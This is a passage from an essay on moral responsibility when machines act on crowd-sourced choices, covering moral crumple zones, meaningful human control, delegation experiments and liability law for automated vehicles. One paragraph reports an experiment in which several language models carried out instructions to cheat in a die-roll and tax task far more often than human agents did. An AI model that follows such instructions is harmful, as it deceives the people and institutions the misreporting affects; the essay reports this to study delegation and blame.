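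One way to deal with the problem of many hands is to hold the whole group responsible. Courtenage accepts that companies and universities can be responsible for what they do. To have control, such a body must be able to propose options, evaluate them, choose one and carry it out, and its committees, policies and voting procedures make this possible. The carmaker meets this condition, but the million visitors don't, because they could not propose an option, had no way to meet and had no power over the car. They also cannot change their minds as a group, whereas a company's staff can revise its policy after a death. A public panel that sets its own agenda and reviews the results each year would come closer, though it would still depend on the carmaker to act on its decisions.

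### The nearest person

When responsibility is unclear, people may blame whoever is closest to the failure. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls that person a moral crumple zone. The person takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Her examples are operators who had limited control over an automated system but bore most of the blame when it failed.

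The crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona fits this description. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber, which owned the car, was not criminally liable. They charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Vasquez was at fault, because she was supposed to be watching the road and apparently was not. But Elish argues that an operator can attract blame out of proportion to her control, and Vasquez had not written the software that kept reclassifying Herzberg.

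After the crash, some angry Arizonans attacked self-driving cars and harassed their passengers, who had nothing to do with it. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) note this in *Hiding Behind Machines* and connect it with what John Danaher calls the retribution gap, in which people want to punish somebody for a harm that a machine caused, but no suitable person is available.

Each crowd design has somebody who could end up taking the blame. For the fan it is the worker, whose number the platform could trace and who is probably too poor to hire a lawyer. At the food charity it is the dispatcher, who makes the final choice. It makes sense to keep a person in charge of the last step if she has the time and information to disagree with the software, but if she doesn't, her main function may be to take the blame.

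### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. A system could meet both conditions while running unattended.

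The fan fails the tracking condition because nothing in it could respond to Hana's illness, which was the most important reason to cool her. It can't respond to the worker's reasons either. If he had written "Ivan, unless the thin one is ill", the software would have used only the number. A company that sold the fan could meet the tracing condition if one of its engineers understood these limits and accepted responsibility for them. The worker can't be that person because he knows almost nothing about the device.

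The car does somewhat better on tracking, because it responds to how many people are in danger and whether they are crossing legally. But if its weights favour women over men or rich people over homeless people, it responds to differences that most people want it to ignore. Averaging can also overrule the reasons of most voters, as it did when Ben's extreme weights saved the passenger. Whether the car meets the tracing condition depends on the carmaker. If a safety manager has studied the weights, watched the car's choices in simulations and approved them, Jonas's family has somebody to question. But a vote meant to close the responsibility gap can create one if everybody at the company assumes that the public made the decision and nobody looks closely enough to answer for it.

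### Moved, diluted or welcome

Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, deny that machines create responsibility gaps. In a simple version of the argument, anyone who puts an unpredictable machine to work knowingly accepts a risk, like someone who lets a dangerous dog off its lead. On this view, responsibility lies with the people who deployed the machine, and a carmaker that lets a crowd set its priorities is responsible for that decision.

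The difficult case is a carmaker that did everything well. Suppose it tested and published the weights, removed sex and status from them, and maintained the brakes, but the brakes failed anyway and somebody was going to die. The carmaker partly caused Jonas's death, but it may have done nothing blameworthy. This leaves a gap in responsibility only if somebody deserves blame for every death, and some accidents are nobody's fault. The carmaker still owes Jonas's family an explanation, which it can always give.

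People who worry about dilution argue as follows.

1. Responsibility for an outcome is shared among everybody who helped to decide it.
2. The more people share it, the less each one has.
3. With a million voters, each has practically none.
4. So nobody answers for the outcome.

Several people can each be fully responsible for the same outcome, so the second premise is wrong to treat responsibility as a fixed amount divided among them. If two men push a car over a cliff with somebody inside, each is guilty of the whole killing. The million voters have little responsibility because each did little and knew even less, and adding more voters doesn't reduce the carmaker's responsibility. The argument does describe a real danger, though, because a company can talk as if responsibility were divided this way. "A million people chose this" sounds like an answer, and it may stop people asking who chose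 the million and what the company did with their replies.

Danaher argued in 2022 that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Someone who makes a tragic choice may feel guilty for years, even if no one could have chosen better. Leaving the choice to a machine spares people this guilt, while handing it to another person only moves the burden to them. Danaher accepts that delegating to machines has drawbacks and does not recommend it for every hard decision.

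Danaher's argument supports a machine that decides alone better than one that asks a crowd. When the fan posts a dilemma, it passes the burden to a stranger who gets a few cents for it. If the worker later learned about Hana, he might feel terrible whether or not he was at fault. A website spreads the burden across so many visitors that they probably feel none, and on Danaher's view this is the better argument for it. But relieving the people who decide doesn't help those who want an explanation, such as Jonas's family, so a hospital or carmaker that uses this argument should still name somebody to give one.

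### Experiments on delegation and blame

People seem to behave worse when they can get a machine to do something dishonest without explicitly telling it to. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had 597 people report ten die rolls, paying more for higher numbers. Some reported the rolls themselves. Others instructed a simple program to do it by writing a rule for each number, choosing a set of examples to train it on, or setting a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

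| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95 percent |
| Wrote explicit rules | About 75 percent |
| Chose training examples | About 50 percent |
| Set a goal on the dial | About 15 percent |

A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people avoid the discomfort of telling a machine to cheat. The fan's dials and a carmaker's choice of crowd are also indirect instructions. A carmaker that wanted its cars to protect their passengers could poll only car buyers and never write down such a rule. Köbis and colleagues did not test this, but their results give a reason to ask a company why it chose its crowd.

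Köbis and colleagues also compared how people and language models carry out instructions. Human agents followed roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money. Four models followed about 60 percent in a task about tax and about 95 percent in the die task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the figures may not hold for current ones. An explicit ban at the end of each instruction worked best at preventing this, but somebody has to write a separate ban for each task. The human refusals suggest that one benefit of keeping people in a system is that they can refuse. The fan's job has no number for refusing, so the fan loses this benefit.

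Wording may also reduce cheating. In *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues found less cheating when the wording gave people moral cues, but not when they learned which setting produced which behaviour.

Delegating can also reduce punishment. In the experiment by Feier and colleagues, participants solved logic puzzles and then chose whether their own score or a delegate's would determine another participant's pay. The delegate was either a person or an algorithm that performed as well as the people in the room. The affected participants could then reward or punish the person who had made that choice. After a good result, the type of delegate made no difference, but after a bad one, people who had relied on the algorithm were treated more leniently than those who had relied on a person. The delegators apparently did not expect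 this, since they chose the algorithm no more often than a person. Nobody has shown whether a company would be treated more leniently for saying that the public had decided.

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) came closest to testing a machine that relies on a crowd. Participants chose between a $5 donation for a mosquito net for one child and a $7 donation for vitamin A for seven children, or delegated the choice. In the first study, 17 percent delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75 percent when it was another person. In a larger study with German and American samples, 27.8 percent delegated to an AI and 18.3 percent to a person. People who delegated felt less responsible than those who chose for themselves, and the difference was larger when the delegate was an AI. Some of them may have delegated because they already felt less responsible. People also rated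 AI as better at such decisions when they could delegate a real donation to it than when the donation was hypothetical, which suggests that they were partly talking themselves into delegating.

The AI was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves. In effect it stood in for a crowd, like the models that replace voters in a car. But the participants were not told this, so the study can't show whether knowing that the AI's answer was based on people's choices would have made them feel more or less responsible. It would be easy to repeat the study with a sentence telling them how the AI was trained.

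Other experiments examined groups without machines. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, offered people €10 to let a healthy mouse die. Of those who decided alone, 46.0 percent took the money. When people decided in groups of eight, and one acceptance was enough to kill all eight mice, 58.6 percent took it, and every mouse in every group died. Participants who thought that their own choice was unlikely to matter were more willing to take the money. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, so the experiment saved some of them.)

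A majority vote works differently. In *Voting and (im)moral behavior*, Hansson, Persson and Tinghög (2022) gave Swedish students a choice between keeping about $7.50 and giving it to UNICEF for measles vaccine. Of those who decided alone, 21.1 percent kept the money, and of those who voted in groups of 49, 21.4 percent voted to keep it. In a second experiment, with groups of five, people took money from a charity in 51 percent of decisions when they decided alone and voted to take it in 44 percent. A third experiment used the median of the group's proposals and found no significant difference.

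The model that Falk and colleagues use helps to explain the contrast. Let p be the chance that a person's choice decides the outcome, and c the moral cost to him of the bad outcome, with the value of the money set at 1. In the mouse groups he gets the money whatever the others do, so he takes it if

1 ≥ p × c

and a small p makes this easier. In a majority vote he gets the money only if his side wins, so his vote affects both the money and the harm with the same probability. He votes for the money if

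p × 1 ≥ p × c

where p cancels out, leaving the same choice he would face alone. The voters in a moral survey don't even stand to gain money. But thinking carefully costs time whether or not a vote matters, so a tiny p still gives a voter a reason to hurry. Hansson and colleagues measured selfishness, not care, and their largest group had 49 members. None of these experiments shows how a million people behave when a machine will act on their average, or whom the public would blame for the result.

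### Who pays in law

The law mostly determines who must compensate the victim, without settling who made the moral choice. In Britain, under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer pays when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company answerable to the regulator for how the car drives, and it protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for that driving. The government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027, so in late 2026 it is still incomplete.

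In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable even when not at fault and must carry insurance. For deaths and injuries caused by an autonomous driving function, this liability is capped at €10 million per accident. The keeper must also arrange for a technical supervisor, a person who can shut the driving function down remotely and who may be liable for negligence. If Jonas died in Germany, his family could therefore claim from the taxi company and its insurer without proving that anybody had chosen badly. The press might still make the supervisor a moral crumple zone. The European Union requires motor insurance but largely lets member states decide who is liable for a crash.

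Victims can also claim against the maker of a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The older rules, which left the status of software in doubt, govern earlier products. The new directive also covers digital services that a product needs to work, if the manufacturer controls them. A court might well treat the fan's supply of advice as such a service, and Hana could then claim against the manufacturer for the effects of a stranger's reply. The European Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw a separate proposal on AI liability. Britain still relies on its Consumer Protection Act 1987, which covers software built into a car or a fan but is unclear about software sold separately.

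None of these laws lets a manufacturer defend a setting on the ground that the public voted for it. Under both the British act and the EU directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A survey might help a court decide how much safety that is, but people can be entitled to more than they expect. Under the directive, a manufacturer can escape liability if the defect resulted from complying with a legal requirement, so a vote would protect a carmaker only if a legislature first turned the result into law. The British act of 2024 requires ministers to consult organisations that represent road users, businesses and road safety when writing the safety principles for automated vehicles, but does not require them to follow the replies. In Germany, a carmaker that installed a popular preference for saving the young would break the rule against weighing lives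 by personal characteristics.
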